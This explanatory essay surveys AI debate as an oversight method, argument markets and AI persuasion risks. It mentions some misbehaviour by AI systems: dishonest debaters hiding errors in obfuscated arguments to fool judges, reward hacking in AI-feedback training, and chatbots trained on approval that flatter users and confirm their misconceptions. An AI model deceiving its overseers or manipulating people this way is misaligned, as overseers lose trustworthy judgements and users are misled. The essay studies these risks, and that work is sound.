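# AI systems that argue every side, and whether they aid reasoning or propaganda

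## What it means for a machine to argue every side

Adversarial idea generation is the practice of producing the strongest case for each of several opposed positions, whatever the producer believes. Trial lawyers and student debaters have long done this. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do it in seconds for almost any question. Engineers have also built systems specifically for it, including some in which two AI models argue before a judge and markets in which software agents bet on arguments. People disagree about whether the practice helps audiences work out what is true or supplies propagandists with good prose at little expense.

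In 2026, Joe Weisenthal, a journalist at Bloomberg, wrote that he had become "cynical about human debate and discourse" because language models could so easily produce a cogent-sounding argument for virtually any position. He concluded that debate was almost entirely "a game wholly sealed inside language itself". He had already argued in 2021 that people who lack a large stock of shared premises and knowledge mostly talk past each other.

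Jerusalem Demsas replied in *Who is arguing for?*, an edition of the online magazine The Argument's newsletter. She granted that AI has broken the link between good writing and good thinking. But people who argue in public, she wrote, are usually trying to convince the readers who never post and who quietly revise their views, not each other. A language model can make a case for anything if nobody answers it, but when readers can compare arguments, a case survives only if it withstands the best reply. She recalled a college debate in which the other team wasted a promising topic by proposing to pay a third of US economic output, then more than $6 trillion, to victims of the Iraq War. The debate would have been better if the team had asked a chatbot first. On this view, AI improves the worst arguments, the best must improve in response, and once everyone's prose sounds good, undecided readers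 have only the arguments to go by.

A reader disputed that last step in a comment printed under the newsletter. The reader agreed that whoever was right would gain if language models really found the hardest-to-attack version of everyone's case. But in the reader's experience, the models were good at writing smooth prose that seems to hold together, which makes flaws harder to find. Hiding a weak step behind fluent writing used to be a rare skill, seen mainly in high-profile disputes, but now anyone can have it done on demand. The reader also called the models mediocre at rigorous analysis, a complaint that newer models have made outdated. The worry about smooth prose still applies, since a more capable model may also be better at hiding a gap in an argument.

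Other readers of The Argument raised problems that Demsas had not included. One pointed out that busy people must decide what deserves attention before they read it, and that polished writing has made this harder. Another said that if a chatbot improves the case against vaccinating children, the case is still wrong but takes more effort to answer. These remarks are predictions about how ordinary readers behave when they meet two polished cases. Neither they nor the anecdote about the college debate is evidence, but researchers can test such predictions.

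### Who argues, who judges and what earns a reward

An advocate is a person or AI system assigned or paid to argue for one position. The judge is the person, group or weaker AI model that hears the arguments and decides.

The most familiar system is a chatbot that will write either side of a question. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company wants its chatbot, Claude, to stay factually accurate on political topics, avoid unsolicited opinions, and give the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks for it, in terms that people who hold the view would recognise as their own. One model therefore argues every side, and only the user judges the arguments. Nothing in this arrangement rewards the model for winning. Part of its training uses reinforcement learning, which scores a system's outputs and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Responses score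 higher the more closely they match a list of written character traits, one of which is answering in such a way that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

Anthropic tested six models for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for help from opposite political sides. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six, graded the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 produced broadly similar results on a subsample. A model that wrote three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%. These scores measure whether the two answers match in depth and quality, but not whether a model is guilty of false balance, which means presenting two sides as comparable when most of the evidence backs one of them. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged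 opposing views more often than any other model tested, and it did so in 46% of its responses. A chatbot can therefore argue every side fairly across all its users while many of them read only one side.

Tools with several AI voices can hold a discussion rather than a contest. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a program in which two language models discuss a topic with the user while a third moderates, makes sure the user speaks at least once every three turns, and declares no winner. All twelve people who tried it said it helped them consider multiple perspectives. However, this was a small group reporting on its own experience, and the study did not measure whether anyone's conclusions improved.

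In debate as oversight, two AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can decide which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot check directly. Both debaters see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. Their example is choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. By then the judge has to assess one small point about passports instead of every fact about both places.

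In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had one model play both roles in debates over mathematics problems. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which an AI judge supplies the score.) As Alice, the model writes a solution, and as Bob, it writes a critique. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers use an answer key to measure the results, but not to set the debaters' reward. They tried instructing Bob either to give the strongest evidence against Alice's solution or to confirm solutions that are right. Under both instructions, Bob's reward rises with each vote against Alice.

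In an AI debate, the judge's approval stands in for the truth. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) starts from this premise and examines when debate tracks the truth. If the debate is about the solution to a set of equations, the most convincing answer is also the most accurate, because it is easy to establish who is right. If it is about which of two immigration policies does more good, the most convincing answer may not be the most accurate.

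Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI advocate argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. The comparison comes from Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, who also assigned each debater an answer to defend instead of letting it choose. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used both formats to argue about little-known technologies. In the debates, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancies, a single copy defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, while the judge questioned it. Most people use chatbots in much the same way, putting questions to a single AI, so any advantage of debate over consultancy roughly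 measures what an opponent adds.

In an argument market, people or AI agents stake money, points or reputation on arguments, and a judge or an outcome determines who wins. The website argue.fun runs one for AI agents. According to its instruction file, *arguedotfun* (2026), an agent picks a side of a debate, stakes the site's tokens on it and may attach a written argument. After the deadline, one language model proposes a verdict, several others re-examine the case independently, and the majority decides. Winners get their stakes back and share the losers' stakes. An earlier version of the file limits each argument to 1,000 bytes, about a paragraph, and lets an agent bet on both sides of the same debate or bet without arguing. It also lists what works with AI judges, such as being specific and answering the opposing view. In 2014 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, sketched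 a version of betting on a judge's opinion, which he reposted as *Of arguments and wagers* (2020).

A debater in training and an agent with tokens at stake benefit from being right only if the judge notices. The chatbot's traits favor treating both sides evenly, and it gains nothing if the user believes one essay over the other. The quality of the judging therefore matters a great deal in all these designs.

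### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or attitudes by communication, whether or not the content is true. Manipulation is a narrower kind of influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Propaganda is organised persuasion that serves a sponsor's aim, regardless of whether the audience ends up with true beliefs. A propagandist may use only accurate statements if they serve that aim.

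Suppose a company advertises that nine in ten customers who took its cold tablets recovered within ten days. The figure is correct, but the company knows that about nine in ten people recover in that time without tablets. The advertisement is manipulative because it uses a true statement to lead readers to a false belief. Now suppose a pharmacist who has misread a clinical trial tells a customer that the same tablets shorten colds. The claim is false, but the pharmacist sincerely believes it, explains why, and hands over the trial report so that the customer can check. A fact-checker who looked only at whether each sentence was true would catch the pharmacist's mistake but miss the company's manipulation.

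Anthropic's constitution for Claude draws a similar line. It recognizes that technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading framing can be used to deceive, and it describes manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency. But it makes an exception for performative assertions, which both speakers know are not sincere first-person claims that something is true. Claude therefore does not lie when it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request, even if the essay departs from its own assessment.

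That reasoning holds between the chatbot and the user who requested the essay. It applies less once the user posts the essay under a human name, because its readers never shared that understanding. Anthropic's document covers such cases under avoiding harm rather than under its rules on honesty, so the model's response should depend partly on what effects the text might have outside the conversation. There is usually no way to tell from the conversation whether the essay is homework for a student debater or one of a thousand posts for a sponsor.

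### Where the positions part

People hold three views about what these systems do. Some think contests between advocates expose falsehood, because each side has a reason to find the other's errors and show them to the audience. Others think the systems produce more persuasion and make manipulation look fair. A third group thinks the result depends on how people check the claims, so the same two advocates can inform one audience and mislead another.

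Whether these systems aid reasoning depends largely on whether truth has an advantage in argument. Irving and his co-authors base their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they acknowledge that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Researchers have worked out the theory behind the claim in some detail, along with its main difficulty, the obfuscated argument, which is a false argument containing an error that the opponent cannot locate with reasonable effort. Demsas's critic described a similar everyday problem, in which a reader senses that something is wrong in a fluent essay but cannot say where.

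Opposed arguments might also cancel out. If two advocates are equally skilled, a reader could keep their original opinion, which would make the contest harmless and perhaps useless. The reader could just as easily end up better informed, or more confused. The commenter who raised the problem of smooth prose feared confusion, because two polished cases could reach opposite conclusions without ever addressing the same point of fact, and the reader would learn nothing about which to believe.

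Opposing arguments can cancel each other out only if both reach the audience, which depends on who controls the supply. Social media feeds, unlike debates before a judge, don't guarantee each side a turn. Demsas assumed that everyone will have access to the same help. Many people can use a chatbot, but fewer have the money to distribute what it writes or the power to configure it. Anthropic lets businesses that build products on Claude turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics. It gives the example of one-sided material for debate practice.

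Persuasion experiments also differ from public life. Researchers usually measure persuasion in people who have agreed to read what they are given, and they report it in percentage points, meaning either the difference between two percentages or steps on a 0 to 100 attitude scale. Outside a study, the same people can scroll past the argument, distrust its source or forget it within days. An effect of several points in an experiment may shrink to almost nothing in an election, or it may grow if a sponsor can cheaply repeat the message to millions.

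## The case that open contest favours the truth

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of the old belief that truth comes out of argument between opponents. He argued that a society loses something whenever it silences an opinion. If the opinion is right, people lose the chance to correct a mistake. If it is partly right, they lose a piece of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Mill thought they lose something even when it is wrong. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote, because people who never have to answer an objection forget the reasons for their own belief and repeat it by rote.

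Mill wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, since a teacher who rejects an argument rarely presents it at full strength. A chatbot writing both sides on request does not obviously meet that demand. But Mill came close to describing adversarial idea generation when he wrote that, where an important truth has no real opponents, people must imagine some and supply them with the strongest arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up".

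A person can understand a belief better after hearing its opponents and still be wrong about it. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber gave a reason to think that argument also helps people reach the right answer. They argued that human reasoning evolved for persuading others and for judging others' attempts to persuade. If so, people should be lazy and one-sided when they look for arguments on their own, and much more demanding when they judge someone else's.

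Some of their main evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, showing E, K, 4 and 7. People must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but only about one in ten people working alone finds it. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to small groups of students in 1998, about three-quarters of the groups solved it. In a 2016 experiment, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues showed people their own earlier arguments as if someone else had written them. More than half of those who did not notice rejected the arguments.

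The card puzzle is a favourable case, though, because once somebody explains that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, the rest of the group can see it. The students could also question one another until they were satisfied, which someone reading two finished essays cannot do. Mercier and Sperber accept that people who already agree tend to talk each other into more extreme views.

### What rivals reveal and what they can invent

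Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which advocates can withhold information but cannot lie. Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) examines a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision but can verify whatever they report.

Suppose a hospital committee is deciding whether to buy a scanner and would score four facts about it: it finds more tumours (+3), works faster (+2), needs expensive repairs (−4) and exposes patients to more radiation (−2). The total is −1, so the hospital should not buy it. If the committee hears only from the manufacturer, it learns about the tumours and the speed, counts +5 and buys the scanner. A shrewder committee would know that scanners differ in repair costs and radiation, notice that the manufacturer had mentioned neither, and assume the worst about both. Milgrom and Roberts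 found that a decision-maker this sophisticated and well informed may not need competing advocates.

If a second advocate wants the hospital to keep its old machine, every fact helps one of the two advocates, so one of them reports it. Even a naive committee then only has to add up the numbers. Competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can therefore make up for a decision-maker's lack of sophistication. This is the strongest economic argument for hearing both sides, because it implies that the least informed decision-makers benefit most.

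The opposition has to be real, however. If the second advocate sells a different scanner with the same high radiation, it will bring up the repair costs but not the radiation. The committee then reaches a total of +1 and buys. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) studied a broader set of situations in which several senders choose what to communicate, and found that the effect of competition on how much information is revealed is ambiguous in general.

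The result also fails if the advocates can invent facts that the committee cannot check. The manufacturer might cite an invented trial in which the scanner shortened hospital stays, worth +2, and bring the total to +1. The opponent knows that no such trial took place and says so, but the committee cannot tell who is lying. The opponent may do better to invent a trial of its own. Once both sides can say anything, their statements no longer depend on the facts. A sensible committee would ignore them and rely on what it believed beforehand, while a naive one would believe whichever side lied more convincingly. If the committee can telephone the hospital that supposedly ran the trial, an advocate who invents one risks being caught.

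### How debate narrows a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues expect lying to be harder than refuting a lie because a false answer needs further false statements to support it, and the opponent can choose which of them to attack. In a game they built, two players argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the photograph, but each player may reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says it is a cat and points to its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below that spot. They go on until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice then reveals. The researchers played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, as long as the players knew what they were doing.

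Nobody can fake a pixel, so this game meets the condition that Milgrom and Roberts set. Irving and his colleagues recognised how important that condition is. They wrote that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin.

The researchers also tested debate between programs, using images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two programs took turns choosing the six pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though it had to defeat all nine possible false digits for an image to count as a win. Requiring the liar to commit to one false digit at the start helped the honest program considerably in this small game, since its success rate fell to 74.4% without that rule.

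The same narrowing works on calculations that are far too long for the judge. One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. The rules require her to say how many lie in each half of the range. She gives four for 1 to 8, which is correct, and three for 9 to 16, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice must split it again:

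| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice splits her claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

The judge now has to check only whether 15 is prime, and it isn't, because it is 3 times 5. Wherever Alice puts her extra prime, Bob can find it by narrowing the range in the same way. Each doubling of the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the primes up to a million takes about 20 rounds. If Alice gives the right total at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

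Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem by replacing the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single advocate gives H a piece of evidence, x, H can settle the questions in a class called NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. A completed sudoku grid is such a proof, because it may be hard to find but is easy to verify. The advocate wins on question q if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some x exists that H accepts.

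An opponent, Bob, adds a reply, y. Alice now wins if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning she can say something that H will accept whatever Bob replies. More turns add more alternations of "there is a move" and "for every reply". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on turns. A written proof might have to cover every possible reply, but if two perfect players play the game once, a novice can count the score and learn the answer. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

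The theorem assumes that debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power, and Irving and his co-authors present it as an analogy for what human judges might achieve. Go also suits the argument unusually well because it is already a contest with a winner. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* acknowledges that few problems come in that form.

The rules of these AI debates differ from those of a courtroom or a debating club. Both debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points and ignoring the rest, which keeps debates short but may strike human judges as unfair. A debater may also say that a question is too hard to settle, but has to defend that claim like any other, because otherwise claiming ignorance would always be the safest answer.

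### Arguments whose errors nobody can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half of the range contained the false count, because the primes up to 16 are easy to count. On harder questions, a debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this had happened repeatedly when they tried the method with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters had begun with more familiar tricks, which the researchers found rules to counter. To prevent evasive answers, they made each side set out definite claims. Some debaters changed what they meant by a word halfway through, so the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know how the argument had since developed. A shifting definition would then show up as a contradiction. But Barnes and Christiano had no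 remedy for obfuscated arguments.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, illustrates the problem. Fast tests can show that a number has factors without finding them, and finding them is much harder. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors (other than itself), picks some number X, and splits the claim into two parts, that there are no factors below X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false, but would need to know where the factors are to say which. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range, and almost every piece the judge inspects will turn out to be true.

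Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor therefore proves little. The physics questions in their experiments worried them more. They describe a general method for defending a wrong answer. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater has a stock of false but reasonable-sounding premises from which almost anything follows.

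An honest argument can look much the same to the judge as a dishonest one. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 steps, and a careful person would be 99% sure of each. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 steps hold is only about 37%. The opponent can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the honest debater can answer only that every step checked so far was fine, which is also what a dishonest debater with one well-hidden error would say.

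Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it. They also worked out that, under this rule, if the debaters have limited computing power, the questions debate can settle shrink from the complexity class PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also toss coins, so in theory most of what the second debater added is lost.

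### Rules that allow for hidden errors

One remedy is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob can then find an error by going through the steps one at a time. He points to the step he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that under such rules the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. If an AI system drafted a long contract, for example, the people training it could judge the result by showing a human rater a small, fixed number of sentences.

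Three years later Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of the record a judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation. Bob disputes one operation, and the judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that operation and its two input values. Identifying one of m operations takes log₂ m bits (yes-or-no digits), so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits in all, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

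The researchers' figure of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits is closer to a minimum, since the judge needs about that many whenever the answer depends on every bit of the input. If the computation's length is the cube of the input's, the upper limit rises to about 63 bits, which is still tiny compared with the input. Only the judge saves work, because Alice still has to write everything down. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

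Writing everything down may be impossible because, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation even though the version a human could judge is too long to produce. The debaters then have to go back to splitting the question into parts and exploring only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by giving Bob an easier job than finding the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's figure is too high or too low, and says which. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge directly. Alice gains points if she was right about the direction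 of Bob's error and loses them if she was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten subclaims, nine true and one false, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says Bob's figure is too low and the human judges the next step, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 every time. The scoring therefore favours a debater who knows her argument is sound over one who only hopes nobody will find the flaw in it.

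Honest debaters face a different danger under these rules. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 subclaims, all of them true. Bob can insist that the conclusion is false while rating every subclaim 99% likely, since one false subclaim would be enough. Each rating is only one percentage point too low, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging it. The protocol therefore works for honest debaters only when their arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates for the subclaims have little effect on the estimate for the conclusion.

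The number ρ (rho) measures an argument's stability. Whenever each subclaim of a ρ-stable argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose an argument concludes that most of 99 studies support a drug, because 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. For the argument that needs all 100 of its subclaims, ρ is 100.

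An honest Alice can always win with a stable argument. If Alice is dishonest, Bob can keep her average reward low whether or not her argument is stable. An unstable argument loses even when it is true, which the protocol's designers regard as erring on the side of safety. Their guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to each one. Their claim that Bob needs computing power "comparable" to Alice's is true only if she splits each claim into very few parts. For q subclaims, the bound on Bob's effort contains a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, which is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. An earlier version of the proof also had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the co-authors found and corrected.

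Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but doubted that it changed much. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary written for other researchers, she said the protocol did not solve the examples she and Christiano had given. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might hide an error, but she was concerned with how to recognise the long, delicate arguments that are nevertheless right. Irving agreed that obfuscated arguments might still be a problem in practice and wanted more experiments with people. In the summary, he and Brown-Cohen note that a claim has a stable argument if enough independent pieces of evidence support it. They leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a judge could tell that it is independent.

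Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler procedure for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. For example, if 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, a single bad study could reverse the result. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the subclaims combine, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

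If Alice claims that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug and the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about one chance in four of picking a false one. With three levels of subclaims, he reaches a false claim at the bottom at least once in 64 attempts, on average. The full argument has nearly a million claims at the bottom, but about 300 attempts would give him a 99% chance of catching Alice. He does not have to know which studies are bad, and the guarantee holds for every question.

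Unlike in the cat-and-dog example, Bob now works like an auditor who draws receipts from a box and needs to know how many bad ones would matter. Li and colleagues also proved that no other procedure can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which the debaters can consult but not inspect. A long argument that a single error would ruin therefore still takes a lot of work to check, whatever the rules. Mathematical proofs are arguments of this kind, but computers can check them. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to verify the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest.

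If debate relies so heavily on random checks, the second debater may not always be necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able AI models, one of which is truthful. Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that a judge who can question a single untrusted advocate can settle any problem in PSPACE that has an exact mathematical definition. That method breaks down when the answer depends on human judgement or some other black box, which was the original reason for adding an opponent. Chen and colleagues showed that one advocate is still enough if errors in a small fraction of them would not change the answer, because the judge can then spot-check the human judgements. This requirement is close to stability, and for arguments that meet it, truth can have an advantage without any contest, as it did for the shrewd hospital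 committee.

### A judge who gets the small things right

The protocols with two debaters also assume that the opponents are well matched. In the comments under the prover-estimator summary, Irving said that Bob has to know what Alice knows, which is easiest to arrange when both are copies of one model and Bob can see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is a stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob cannot answer. People who argue in public are seldom as evenly matched as two copies of one model.

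Every debate under these rules also ends with someone judging a small claim, and the theorems assume that this judgement is usually right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei were unsure about this from the beginning. People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge believes, Bob's best reply may depend on facts that both debaters accept and the judge does not. That final claim may also involve concepts the judge has never met, as in a dispute about one line of an advanced proof. The judge might still see whether the line follows from the ones before it, but the three authors expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on that.

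Random mistakes are fairly easy to reduce by adding judges. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three judges is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Extra judges don't help if they all make the same mistake. Irving was most concerned about these shared mistakes, and he gave an example from his own field. Many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research, and people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. An honest debater could narrow the dispute over such a scheme to its one weak step and still lose, because every available judge wants the scheme to work.

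## The case that cheap arguments favour propagandists

The debate protocols guarantee that the judge hears a reply from a well-matched opponent and that the final claim is small enough to check. People who expect AI to help propagandists are thinking of someone reading arguments on the internet, who has neither guarantee.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for an early design for electronic money, feared a system that would let a user enter any conclusion, including a moral one, name a target audience, and get back the most convincing arguments for it. Dai thought that people could then no longer join any discussion, online or offline, "without risking their object-level values being hijacked". Another writer, Benquo, asked whether most people already live in that world. Others can exploit them if they take arguments at face value, so they ignore clever reasoning and ask whether the speaker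 seems friendly.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quoted both remarks in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) but made a milder forecast. He labelled the essay, which is on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, as speculation. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, leaving people somewhat worse at working out together what is true. He thought even a modest decline would matter, because a society that reasons badly is slower to notice and solve its other problems.

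The tools he had in mind include chatbots, news feeds, software that tests messages on different groups, and "coaches" that read a conversation and suggest what to say next. Earlier propagandists had to learn from slow, unreliable feedback, whereas an AI system can learn from millions of conversations. Small improvements can also compound. If each round of sharing spreads a message 10% further than it otherwise would, the message reaches nearly seven times as many people in the twentieth round.

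Kokotajlo thought it possible but improbable that truth would win if every side had powerful argument-making software, because two decades of widespread internet use did not seem to him to have had that effect. This is weak evidence, because it rests on his impression that public reasoning had got worse. He also allowed that the right rules of debate might help truth win in some areas. His main worry was that large movements, which have more money and data, would get better tools than smaller ones and grow larger still, until a few powerful ideologies remained.

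A short story by Jack Clark, which Kokotajlo added to the essay, shows a different use. A general whose government faces online criticism of a new rule orders his staff to start a conflict with at least three sides and make sure nobody wins. The government argues every side without caring which one anyone believes, and within hours people are arguing about how rules get made instead of about the new rule.

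Engineers have since built something close to Dai's machine. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes an AI that argues policy debates with evidence readers can trace to its sources. Its developers warn that others could use its line-by-line rebuttals to flood online forums and create a false impression of consensus. The quoted evidence could make a case look respectable if nobody checks its source. They also acknowledge that a system trained to change the judge's mind may learn tricks that have little to do with accuracy.

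### Persuasion by a trusted companion

Barnes, who had reported the problem with obfuscated arguments, doubted that a machine could change people's minds quickly. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, written when GPT-3 was a leading language model, she reasoned that human ancestors gained both from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution probably left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change someone's mind. Campaigners have looked hard for such ways, but the effects she found in the research were small. She also thought people had exaggerated the influence of social media.

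Friends and spouses probably have much more influence, partly because they spend so much time together. No sponsor could afford to give every voter a charming human companion, but AI companions could be cheap. Barnes also imagined an assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters that its user can check. The user comes to trust it and then believes it on other matters without needing a brilliant argument, even when he or she cannot check the answer.

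She estimated that, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, a persuasive companion and a persuasive assistant each had a 30% chance of being possible at least a year before AI systems could make long-term strategic plans. She gave a 15% chance to a system that could win over people who knew it might be lying. She called these "very made-up numbers". She also calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who can report their opinions afterwards, which would provide a lot of training data.

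Barnes expected persuasive AI to change which ideas survive. Ideologies already have an advantage over their rivals if their followers are taught to recruit others and shut out doubt. At present, parents and preachers pass on their ideas imperfectly, and people drop some ideas that turn out to be false. Better persuasion would let movements pass on their beliefs more exactly and keep their members, so truth would have less effect on which movements grow. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a company that trains a chatbot on customers' approval will tend to get one that tells people what they want to hear and confirms their misconceptions. Barnes still estimated that the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

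By 2026 the worry had spread well beyond bloggers. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by thirty researchers, names persuasion and manipulation as one of three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. The other two are that people may lose mental skills by leaving their thinking to machines, and that people and AI systems that learn from each other may draw on a narrower range of ideas. The researchers expect the three to reinforce one another. They also think AI could improve public reasoning more than any earlier technology, though not by default.

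### Why a persuasive case used to be expensive

Lawyers, advertisers and lobbyists are paid to find persuasive things to say. A frequently cited 1995 estimate put persuasion at a quarter of GDP. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard*, Wojtowicz (2024) asked why this work takes so much skilled labour, even when the relevant facts are public.

In Wojtowicz's model, a sender knows a list of facts and reports some of them to a receiver. The sender wants the receiver's belief in a claim, E, to reach some threshold, p. The problem is to determine whether any selection of facts, R, gives π(E | R) ≥ p, where π(E | R) is the probability that the receiver assigns to E after hearing R. Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as any other problem in NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check.

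Suppose a company wants a town to approve a quarry and has 30 true findings to choose from. One study settles the worry about groundwater but mentions blasting at night. Another shows that the blasting is quiet but also that lorries will pass the school. The company cannot tell whether a finding will help without knowing which others it will report, and 30 findings allow more than a billion selections. It can quickly work out how convincing any one selection would be. But nobody knows a method that always finds a convincing selection quickly, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

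Wojtowicz's published proof has a gap. In the case he constructs, every fact helps the sender, who can therefore report them all without searching. The theorem is still true, because the search is hard when facts help in one way and hurt in another. Choosing the fewest findings that together answer every objection is a version of set cover, which computer scientists have known to be NP-complete since the 1970s.

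"Easy to check" here means that the receiver can easily confirm that the selected facts support the claim, not that the claim is true. Wojtowicz's receiver also takes the report at face value, whereas the shrewd hospital committee in Milgrom and Roberts's model would ask why the company chose these findings and what it left out.

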